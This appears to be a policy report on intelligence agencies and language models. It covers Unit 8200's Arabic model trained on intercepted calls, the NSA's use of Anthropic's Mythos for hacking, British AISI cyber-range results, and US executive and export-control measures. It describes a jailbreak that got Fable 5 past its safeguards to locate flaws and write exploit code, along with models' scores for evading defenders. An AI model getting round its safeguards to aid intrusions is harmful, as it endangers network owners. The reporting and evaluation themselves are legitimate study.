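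The unit most likely continued training an open-weight model and then fine-tuned it to answer questions. This is an inference, because +972 Magazine does not report the starting weights, the model's size or the compute used. The unit could also have trained a smaller model from scratch and accepted weaker general ability. Preslav Nakov, one of the developers of Abu Dhabi's Jais models for Arabic, advises builders of single-language models to train foundation models and not only fine-tune open ones. In his lecture slides, Nakov (2025) also recommends using a tokenizer suited to the language's alphabet. A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens, and one made for English tends to split Arabic words into many small pieces, so every sentence becomes longer and takes more compute to process.

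Only part of the 100 billion words came from surveillance. Sayedoff said the team had tried to collect all the Arabic data the state had ever held. At 150 words a minute, 100 billion words of speech would last about 11 million hours. That is too much to transcribe by hand, so software must have transcribed most of whatever came from phone calls, and its mistakes would have gone into the training text. MBZUAI's *How dialectal pretraining improves Arabic automatic speech recognition* (2025) explains that better transcription also needs dialect recordings.

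Another part of the Israeli military took a cheaper approach with Genie, a chatbot for command centres. Wullman reports in *Like ChatGPT, only secret* that Genie combines an open model with a search of the military's own operational data. Its developers chose this method because it restricts answers to approved sources and lets Genie cite them. Unit 8200's chatbot probably needs such a search too. Ori Goshen, a founder of the Israeli AI company AI21 Labs, said an officer could use such a tool to find out whether two people had ever met. Training on millions of calls teaches a model how people talk, but does not reliably store who met whom.

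### What the unit had that companies lacked

Unit 8200's advantage was its data. One of the sources said that transcripts of phone calls and WhatsApp chats barely exist on the internet, and not in the quantity needed for training. A company could pay people to record themselves in Palestinian Arabic, but it could not lawfully collect a whole population's private calls. Because an intelligence service can collect them, secret data may be the one ingredient of a model that it has more of than any frontier company.

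The advantage covers only one group of dialects and one task, though, and nobody has published a test that compares the unit's model with commercial ones. Specialised Arabic models often lose such comparisons. Zawya's *SDAIA study* reports that global models beat Arabic ones in most skill categories on BALSAM, a set of Arabic tests run by a Saudi language academy.

Public developers are also working on the gap that Sayedoff described. In October 2026 two Abu Dhabi institutions launched Jais 3, a family of open models trained on regional dialects (Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's new Arabic AI can understand dialects* (2026) gives the date). The largest has 375 billion weights, and a companion model transcribes the dialects of 19 Arab countries, according to Gulf News' *UAE launches Jais 3, Arabic-native AI for speech, writing and agents*. The test results come from the developers, but if they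 hold up, a service that started today could download much of what Unit 8200 set out to build and use its secret data only for the search system and for code words that no public model would have learned.

A former Western spy chief told the investigators that Israel's use of Palestinians' communications "would not be acceptable" in other agencies. Part of Unit 8200's lead over other agencies may therefore come from looser limits on what it may do with intercepted calls.

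The unit had the data from the start but made no progress until it had people with the expertise, who arrived when the military called up its reserves for the war that began in October 2023. They included language model specialists from Google, Meta and Microsoft, along with some of Goshen's employees, and they brought knowledge that one security source said only a very exclusive group of companies had possessed. Google said that its employees' reserve duty was not connected to the company. Few other countries could copy this method; the CIA, for example, cannot call up Google's engineers.

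The Israeli military has since begun training more of its own staff. Twenty soldiers completed the second run of a course for AI researchers, according to Ynet's *Meet the IDF’s new AI researchers reshaping military intelligence and operations*. The course lasts six weeks, which is enough time to teach data scientists to apply existing tools but not to train replacements for people who have built large models professionally. Wullman reports that only about 15 top AI specialists join the military each year.

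Israel kept buying from companies while it built its own model. An Associated Press investigation, carried by Fortune (2025), found that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times what it had been just before the attack of 7 October. The military got OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, although OpenAI had earlier refused to deal with Unit 8200 directly.

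In September 2025 Microsoft cut off the unit's access to some of its technology. The unit had broken the terms of service by storing huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian calls in the company's cloud, according to a Guardian report reproduced by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). Microsoft acted only after journalists exposed the arrangement. For a service that expects its suppliers to object, avoiding dependence on them may be a better reason to build its own model than any weakness in commercial ones.

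### Errors, arrests and the military's answer

Goshen, whose staff worked on the project, warned that relying blindly on such a model could lead to mistakes, because language models sometimes produce nonsense that sounds confident. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch called the model a "guessing machine" whose guesses could incriminate people. He added that people who use a tool but did not build it tend to trust it too much.

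Even a very accurate model would flag many innocent people. Suppose it screens a million people, of whom 100 are planning an attack, and classifies 99 per cent of each group correctly. It flags 99 of the attackers and 9,999 other people, so only about one flagged person in a hundred is planning an attack. The harm to innocent people then depends on how carefully someone checks the list. Earlier reporting by +972 Magazine and Local Call described poor checking of results from Lavender, a different AI system that marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. The military knew that about 10 per cent of Lavender's identifications were wrong, and sources said the human check before a bombing was often a "rubber stamp".

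Israeli intelligence sources told the reporters that accuracy was not the most pressing problem in the West Bank. Smaller language models already search intercepted messages there for people who express anger at the occupation, and commanders can read the results in Hebrew without waiting for the unit's language experts. One source said that a division commander sometimes simply wants 100 arrests a month. Vague suspicion is often enough for administrative detention, which lasts six months, can be extended, and involves no charge or trial. Under those rules, a better model finds grounds to arrest more people, even if it makes fewer errors.

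The objection to mass surveillance applies even if nobody uses the model. Campbell pointed out that the unit trained the tool on highly personal conversations it had taken from people who were not suspected of a crime, and that the tool may later cast suspicion on them. Nadim Nashif of the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh said Israel treats Palestinians as laboratory subjects.

The military refused to answer detailed questions, citing the sensitivity of the information. It said that professionals lead a rigorous process whenever it uses such tools, to make the intelligence as accurate as possible. It told The Jerusalem Post that it uses many methods to detect and suppress terrorism. Neither statement addresses the collection of innocent people's calls. The security argument still deserves weight. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, said a tool of this kind could let an analyst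 detect threats that people would miss, though she expected mistakes with serious consequences. No results have been published, so outsiders cannot tell how often the tool has detected such threats or made such mistakes.

### Other services' own models

+972 Magazine reports that the CIA has built a tool similar to ChatGPT to analyse open-source information, and that British intelligence agencies are developding their own language models. It does not say whether the CIA trained the model behind its tool or built software around someone else's. Former British and American security officials told the reporters that Israel takes greater risks than either country when it uses AI in intelligence analysis.

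## The NSA and Claude Mythos: testing a company's model for hacking

Unit 8200 trained its own model partly because commercial models did poorly on the speech the unit wanted to understand. In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic produced a general-purpose model that was unusually good at breaking into computers, which is part of the NSA's core work.

A vulnerability is a mistake in software, or in the way someone has set it up, that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend. An exploit is a program or series of actions that takes advantage of a vulnerability. When a software maker learns of a vulnerability, it can issue a patch, a correction that users have to install. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about. The NSA looks for vulnerabilities in foreign networks so that it can use them to spy, and in American military networks so that someone can fix them.

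It makes sense that a company's model would prove useful for hacking before other kinds of intelligence work. Frontier companies train their models to write and correct code because programmers pay for that, and a model that can find ordinary bugs can often find security flaws too. Testers can also check immediately whether an exploit works, whereas it may take years to learn whether an analyst judged a foreign leader correctly. The model also needs little secret data, because a Chinese ministry and an American bank run much of the same software, and a lot of the relevant code and documentation is public.

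Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. The company considered the model's offensive abilities too dangerous for a general release and gave access to about 40 organisations, 12 of which it named, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The named partners included Google and Microsoft, which were to use Mythos to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic said the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*.

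### What the British tests measured

The most detailed public measurements come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with about 100 staff, some of them from the intelligence agencies. It was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* in The Indian Express. The British government has given it £360 million, while its American counterpart will receive about $10 million this year.

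AISI's shorter tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a single system to retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. A real intrusion links many such steps across many machines. AISI tests whether a model can do this with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for the model to attack.

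One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a 32-step attack to steal sensitive data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI gave the models up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

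In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results in May for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table also includes Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, and Zero Energy, a harder range for which AISI published results in December.

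| Results published | Model | Range | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
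| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more in about one in four such comparisons, even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good. Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, because the earlier version could not finish it at all. AISI's figure for GPT-5.5 also changed. It was 2 of 10 in the first report, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

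A long chain of steps magnifies small differences in skill. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard and that a single failure ends the attempt. A model that finishes 3 attempts in 10 must then succeed at each step 96.3 per cent of the time (0.3^(1/32)), and one that finishes 6 in 10 must succeed 98.4 per cent of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can retry them, but the calculation shows how a modest gain in reliability can double the number of completed attacks.

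AISI also uses its shorter tasks to estimate time horizons for hacking. In February it calculated that the best models' horizon at an 80 per cent success rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with the eight months it had estimated the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not say by how much, because the suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

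By July a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI was already building harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. It imitates a company doing sensitive research, has much stronger protections and contains no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

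GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 attempts, which implies a true success rate of at least 78 per cent in this set-up, with 95 per cent confidence. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur explains that an infrastructure fault caused GPT-6 Astra's one incomplete run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

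Results on the Zero Energy network support the view that an intelligence service cannot settle for a "good enough" model for hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best results on The Last Ones a few months earlier, but it failed every attempt on Zero Energy. A rival with the newer model would have broken into the network for a few hundred dollars, while a service still using GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed.

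### What a simulated network leaves out

The Last Ones has no active defenders, and models face no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded in April only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had gained access to them. Zero Energy does have automated protection, but no person or AI system responds to what it detects. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards and one of the Windows security features. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services, and it lacked patches issued since September. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

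Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, said the results did not prove that AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organization today". He added in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that they also did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

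The tests may also understate what the models can do. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models help a human attacker, which would matter most to an agency with many expert hackers.

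Spies have to stay hidden, but the ranges provide little evidence of whether a model can. A model that finishes The Last Ones in 3 attempts out of 10 has an 83 per cent chance of finishing at least once in five independent attempts. Four failures on a range only use up tokens, but on a foreign ministry's network the first could alert the defenders and end the operation. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing firm Irregular, measured evasion separately. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51, although the score for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85 to 100 per cent. The new model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. If evasion improves more slowly than other hacking skills, the ranges exaggerate how quickly models are becoming useful to a service that wants to read a target's mail undetected for years.

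### Reports of the NSA's use

Axios first reported on 19 April that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, citing two unnamed sources. One of them said use was also spreading within the Defense Department, which was defending its ban on Anthropic in court. The sources did not explain what the NSA was doing with the model, though most other organisations with access were using it to search their own systems for flaws. The NSA did not respond to questions, and the Pentagon and Anthropic declined to comment. The next day Reuters' *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) said the news agency could not immediately verify the report. The NSA's British counterparts have been more open, saying that they have access to Mythos through AISI.

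In June the Financial Times reported that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA, adapting Mythos and guiding staff in using it. TechSpot's account says the NSA was using the model for offensive operations, but that it was unclear whether these included live ones. One person close to the arrangement said only that Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* goes further than this source by adding "against China and Iran" in its headline. It also says the NSA's version was exempt from the Pentagon ban. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report.

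Later that month, an unnamed US official gave an example of defensive use. Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during a red-team test, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). The official stressed that this was not an outside breach. By then, parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

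The New York Times later gave the fullest account, which Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race* summarises. It reported that the NSA was allowed to use versions of Mythos experimentally despite the Pentagon's restrictions. Officials said the agency was testing American military networks and searching for weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Tests were still under way to find out whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks. NSA officials argued that finding and fixing vulnerabilities in military systems would be much harder without Mythos.

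None of these reports quotes an NSA official by name. Several outlets similarly describe the agency's access and defensive testing, and their accounts fit what other organizations with Mythos were doing. The claim of searches in foreign networks comes from unnamed officials, but it is plausible for an agency whose job is to get into such networks. None of the reports identifies a foreign network that the NSA entered using Mythos.

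### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026 the NSA joined a public warning about frontier models, issued by the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). David Imbordino, the NSA's cybersecurity director, was one of six signatories. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) says frontier models will probably exceed industry's expectations and fundamentally transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

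The agencies do not say what will happen within months. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* takes them to mean that the abilities of models such as Anthropic's Fable 5 will be broadly available within the year. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reads the statement as a warning that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses is close. But the statement later says that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years", so the agencies may only be telling company boards to review their defences more often.

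The agencies also say that adversaries already use AI to move faster, but they don't name any or give an example. CyberScoop notes that the statement does not cite secret sources for its conclusion. The agencies may have had such sources, but AISI's published results from April and May would have been enough to justify the warning. The agencies recommend patching faster, replacing old systems, limiting who can reach critical ones and rehearsing for a breach, and they acknowledge that these measures are not new.

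Events have supported the general forecast. Less than six months after the statement, two models solved a range that AISI had expected to last beyond the end of the year. But models with these abilities are not yet free to download. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, and the NCSC's Haigh now expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

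### Was the NSA behind?

Nobody has published a comparison of Mythos with the NSA's own tools, so the NSA's interest in the model is not enough to show that a private company had overtaken the agency at hacking.

An agency can want a model that is worse than its own tools. Suppose a network has 1,000 vulnerabilities. The agency's tools find 900 of them and the model finds 300, including 60 that the tools missed. The agency should still want the model, because an enemy could get in through any of those 60. It should want the model just as much if the figures are reversed and its own tools find only 300. An outsider can't tell the two cases apart without knowing what each found and how much the findings overlap, and the NSA has not released that information. The flaws that Mythos found in classified systems don't show which case is true either, since a flaw may remain because nobody has looked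 for it or because nobody has patched it.

The NSA could also use Mythos to learn which of its own zero-days are likely to be patched next, because Anthropic's partners have been using the same model to find such flaws by the thousand. An agency that spies through a zero-day loses that access once the software's maker finds and patches the flaw. This is a guess about the NSA's motive, but it would apply even if the agency's hackers were far better than any model.

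The ranges do not test some of the NSA's greatest strengths. Every range starts the attacker inside a network, which leaves out the NSA's secret ways of gaining access, such as undersea cable taps and corporate partners. For The Last Ones, AISI's human comparison is a single expert working for 20 hours, but a team with years of knowledge about its target and tools built for the job would do better.

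Some of the evidence does suggest that the agency depended on Anthropic. Officials said the work would be much harder without Mythos, and if they are right, the NSA had no good substitute at the time. But they had a motive to say so, since they were defending their access. The half a dozen Anthropic engineers who helped adapt the model are stronger evidence, because an agency that had built a comparable model itself would presumably not have needed them. Unit 8200 also made little progress with language models until specialists from companies arrived.

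The NSA got access quickly, however. Twelve days after Mythos Preview was announced, Axios reported that the NSA was using it, while the CIA's director complained of waiting at least nine months for a security assessment alone. The NSA probably had no general-purpose model equal to Mythos, but it is unknown whether the agency was behind at hacking as a whole.

### "Unilateral disarmament"

A senior US official who had recently left the government told the New York Times that giving up Mythos completely would be similar to "unilateral disarmament". The argument is that AI could shift the balance in cyber warfare, so a country that gives it up while its rivals carry on will lose some of its ability to attack and to defend itself. According to Mediafax's *Modelul AI care îngrijorează guvernele ajunge în mâinile serviciilor SUA*, a source close to Anthropic told the Financial Times that the United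 States needs offensive abilities to strengthen its defences, because adversaries may build similar tools.

The defensive argument is hard to dispute. If Mythos can find a flaw in a military network, a rival's model may find it a few months later, so the network's owner needs to patch it before then. The offensive argument is less straightforward. When the NSA finds a flaw in software that both Americans and Chinese use, it can report the flaw, which protects both, or keep it secret and use it to spy, which leaves American users exposed. With a stronger model, the agency faces that choice more often, and if rivals have similar models, a secret flaw is less likely to stay secret.

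"Disarmament" also implies that the other side is armed. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that China may well have excellent models that it keeps private, though he did not claim to know. The NSA would also still have had other AI models if Mythos had been banned. In May the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and others, and GPT-5.5 matched the April version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones that month. By July an OpenAI model was ahead of Mythos 5. Switching would have taken time, because the NSA would have had to obtain a version without the usual safeguards and rebuild whatever it had designed around Mythos. The argument was therefore strongest in April, when Mythos had no close competitor. Since the summer it has still been a good argument for giving the NSA some frontier model, but a much weaker reason to insist on Anthropic's.

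## Executive Order 14409: the NSA as assessor of companies' models

The NSA could use Mythos Preview in April because Anthropic chose to share it. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which was meant to make early access routine for the American models that are best at hacking. He gave the NSA's director the job of deciding which models those are.

### How a model becomes "covered"

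Section 3 of the order, which the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out in full, gave three departments 60 days to design the process. They were the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cyber defence agency, CISA). The process has four steps:

1. The departments build a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities".
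2. They set a threshold on that benchmark.
3. The NSA director consults the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others, and then decides whether a model has reached the threshold. If it has, it is a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may choose those partners together with the government.

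Trusted partners, like the organisations that received Mythos Preview, get a model early so that they can fix their systems before attackers get a similar model. The 30 days come before the partners' early access, so the public may wait much longer than a month.

Trump rejected an earlier draft hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May. That draft allowed the government 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. David Sacks, who had led the opposition, called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Sean Cooksey of the lobbying firm BGR (2026) thought Sacks had won very little, since the rest of the order was practically the same. The cut does reduce what the government gains. If models' time horizons double every four months, a 90-day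 head start gives the government models that can complete tasks about 68 per cent longer, and a 30-day head start about 19 per cent longer.

Trump also stated that the section does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order does not specify what happens if the NSA finds a model alarming. On paper, the director can label a model but cannot stop or delay its release.

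### A label that a company cannot refuse

On the day of the signing, Christopher Koopman, head of the think tank the Abundance Institute, pointed out that only part of this process is voluntary, Breaking Defense reports: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." A developer can withhold its model from the government, but it cannot see the benchmark or contest the result. The government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and the order gives nobody a right to challenge them in court.

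Koopman's point is correct, but the label by itself imposes no duty on a company. The NSA also cannot run its benchmark on an unreleased model unless the developer cooperates, so a company that refuses could probably avoid the label until release. After that, the NSA could test the model as any customer can. The label could still harm the company, because foreign customers might avoid a product that an American intelligence service has marked as a hacking tool, and a department with stronger powers could cite the label as grounds for using those powers.

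A company also has good technical reasons to want to see the test. Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks and the threshold is 60 per cent. A model whose true success rate is 55 per cent should fall short, but by chance it will reach the threshold in more than one test in four. The result also depends on how many tokens the testers let the model use and what software they put around it. A developer would need to know these details to challenge the result and ask for a second run.

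A secret threshold also makes it hard for developers to plan. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that a developer should be able to predict before training ends whether its model will face review. Earlier rules relied on training compute. California's bill SB 1047 set the line at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. A company knows that number in advance, but it is a poor measure of danger, since better methods can produce the same abilities with less compute. A test of hacking ability measures the danger more directly but gives developers less certainty. De Mooy suggests publishing the kinds of ability that trigger a review while keeping the tests secret. She points out that export rules for encryption worked this way for decades, with the government publishing the key lengths that brought a product under control and classifying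 its own methods of assessment.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director helps set the standard and then decides who meets it, and that no outside expert is able to catch a mistake. Other agencies take part in both steps, but they all belong to the same administration.

### The case for secrecy

The order gives no reason for classifying the benchmark, but there are good ones. If the NSA builds realistic hacking tasks from weaknesses in military networks, or from methods it uses abroad, publishing the tasks would reveal those weaknesses and methods to the people it is trying to stop. Developers could also train their models on published tasks, which would raise the scores without making the models better at real attacks. A company that wanted to avoid the label could aim just below a published threshold. Foreign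 intelligence services could use a public ranking to choose which model to steal first.

These reasons justify hiding the tasks and some of the results, but they are less convincing for the framework, the set of rules for how companies and the government work together. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmark and thresholds are classified but the framework is not, and that the White House still refuses to publish it. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) adds that officials would not say when companies would begin to use it, although a start date reveals nothing about how to break into a network.

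Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues instead that the framework's real use is to give the government early knowledge of what is coming. The columnist thinks the private sector knows far more about AI safety than the government does, and that nobody can yet certify a model as safe. He argues that early knowledge is valuable for both attack and defence, and that any government would keep it private. If he is right, critics who compare the process to secret drug trials have misunderstood its purpose, which is closer to intelligence gathering than to product approval.

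Outsiders should not treat a completed review as a sign that a model is safe, but companies have an incentive to present it as one. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) lists credibility with the government among the advantages of taking part. De Mooy expects that companies could also advertise that they completed the 30 days.

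### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On the afternoon of 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but with extra safeguards, as The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains.

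American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". Lutnick's order therefore covered foreigners living in America, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He gave no evidence that these two models posed that danger, and Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he gave no basis for considering the restrictions necessary.

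The immediate cause was apparently a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them without a jailbreak. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration says that Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously.

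Both sides had a point. Finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it, so no safeguard can completely block attackers without also hindering defenders. But if rival models could do the same thing, withdrawing Fable 5 denied foreign intelligence services very little. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. If that is true, the Commerce Department overruled the government's own testers three days after the release.

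On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for its own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 remained unavailable. Four days later he lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic had added a safeguard that blocks the behaviour described in the Amazon report and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. According to Reuters, the company also promised to work with the government on protocols for future models, report malicious activity and give designated government partners expanded early access. Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

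The restrictions also showed how poorly the government had coordinated its own policy, because parts of the NSA were among the users who lost access to Mythos 5.

### Was it licensing?

The Straits Times reported that critics described the government's June orders as a de facto licensing scheme. A letter to Lutnick from the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026) called the measure "a license requirement on the public distribution" of a frontier model. The ban on licensing in Trump's order, which had seemed to rule this out, applies only to how officials may read one section, and a later clause preserves every power that departments already have by law. Lutnick relied on a separate law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Others doubted that it applied, because customers use these models remotely and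 export rules do not control remote access. Anthropic complied, and the controls ended before any court had to decide.

OpenAI's experience is better evidence for the critics, because it involved no formal order. On 26 June the company said it had delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and that such reviews were not sustainable. It limited the model to a small group of partners and let officials vet each one. OpenAI could have refused, but it had just seen the government force a competitor to switch off its best products. A voluntary programme puts pressure on companies if they believe refusing could lead to an export control.

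Still, this differed from ordinary licensing because no rule requires every developer to get permission before a release, and a company cannot apply for approval under published conditions. That may be worse for developers, since a licensing law would at least set out criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The two sides therefore disagree more about what the government must prove before stopping a model than about whether it may stop one.

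Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fears that officials could use their say over trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic was in such a conflict, and Lutnick's sparse explanation did not dispel the suspicion. But the government also restricted OpenAI, with which it had no comparable conflict, so hostility to Anthropic cannot fully explain the restrictions.

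### Who takes part, and what it costs

Officials showed a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Constantin. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers meanwhile criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy. On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an intelligence conference, "We want access to all the models." He said there were many conversations with frontier companies but did not name the companies or say whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model.

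Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* points out that "access" could mean several things. The NSA might use a model through the company's own service, run a copy on a government system, or receive it for security tests on classified networks. Only some of these arrangements would let the agency test a model thoroughly. Kosiba's remarks did not establish that the pre-release programme was fully operating. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given the government some form of early access, but that does not prove that either has joined the new framework.

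The programme also covers less than Kosiba's "all" suggests. The White House told developers in August that it would not include open-weight models. Early warning is most valuable for these models because nobody can recall them after release. One could still defend the exclusion on practical grounds, since the NSA can download an open-weight model as soon as it appears, and the best ones have been some months behind the frontier. Chinese models are outside the programme too. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit, told Reuters it was unclear how the administration would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with weaker safeguards in the American market.

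The government has not published the cost of the testing. The nearest reported figure is a classified request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for the CIA, the NSA and other intelligence agencies. Key4biz's *Chip AI, la Casa Bianca prepara 9 miliardi per l'intelligence*, which relays the story from the New York Times, reports that the White House approved the request in the spring. The sum covers more than testing, because the chips would also run models for everyday intelligence work. Congress still had to provide the money, and building data centres that could power and cool the chips would take a long time.

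According to the New York Times report, however, the chip shortage was already limiting the agencies' ability to test or use the latest models on their secret networks. Officials cannot run a classified benchmark on a company's ordinary servers without exposing the tasks to the company, so they need either a copy of the model on a secret network or a cleared facility at the company. The newest models run best on the newest chips, and an agency with only 30 days cannot spend much of that time finding hardware.

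The same report describes a classified contract that Anthropic and the government were completing so that the NSA could keep using the company's products. Officials said the contract would include a clause against using the model on Americans' data, and that the White House wanted to offer similar terms to other AI companies. The NSA was apparently willing to accept a limit close to one that the Pentagon had rejected in February. It gave up less than the Pentagon would have, since the law already restricts what the NSA may do with Americans' communications.

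### The civilian testers

Before the order, the government's best-known tester of models was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit in the Commerce Department and the American counterpart of Britain's AISI. It published some of its results, including a September 2025 report on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and a May 2026 assessment of a newer one, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

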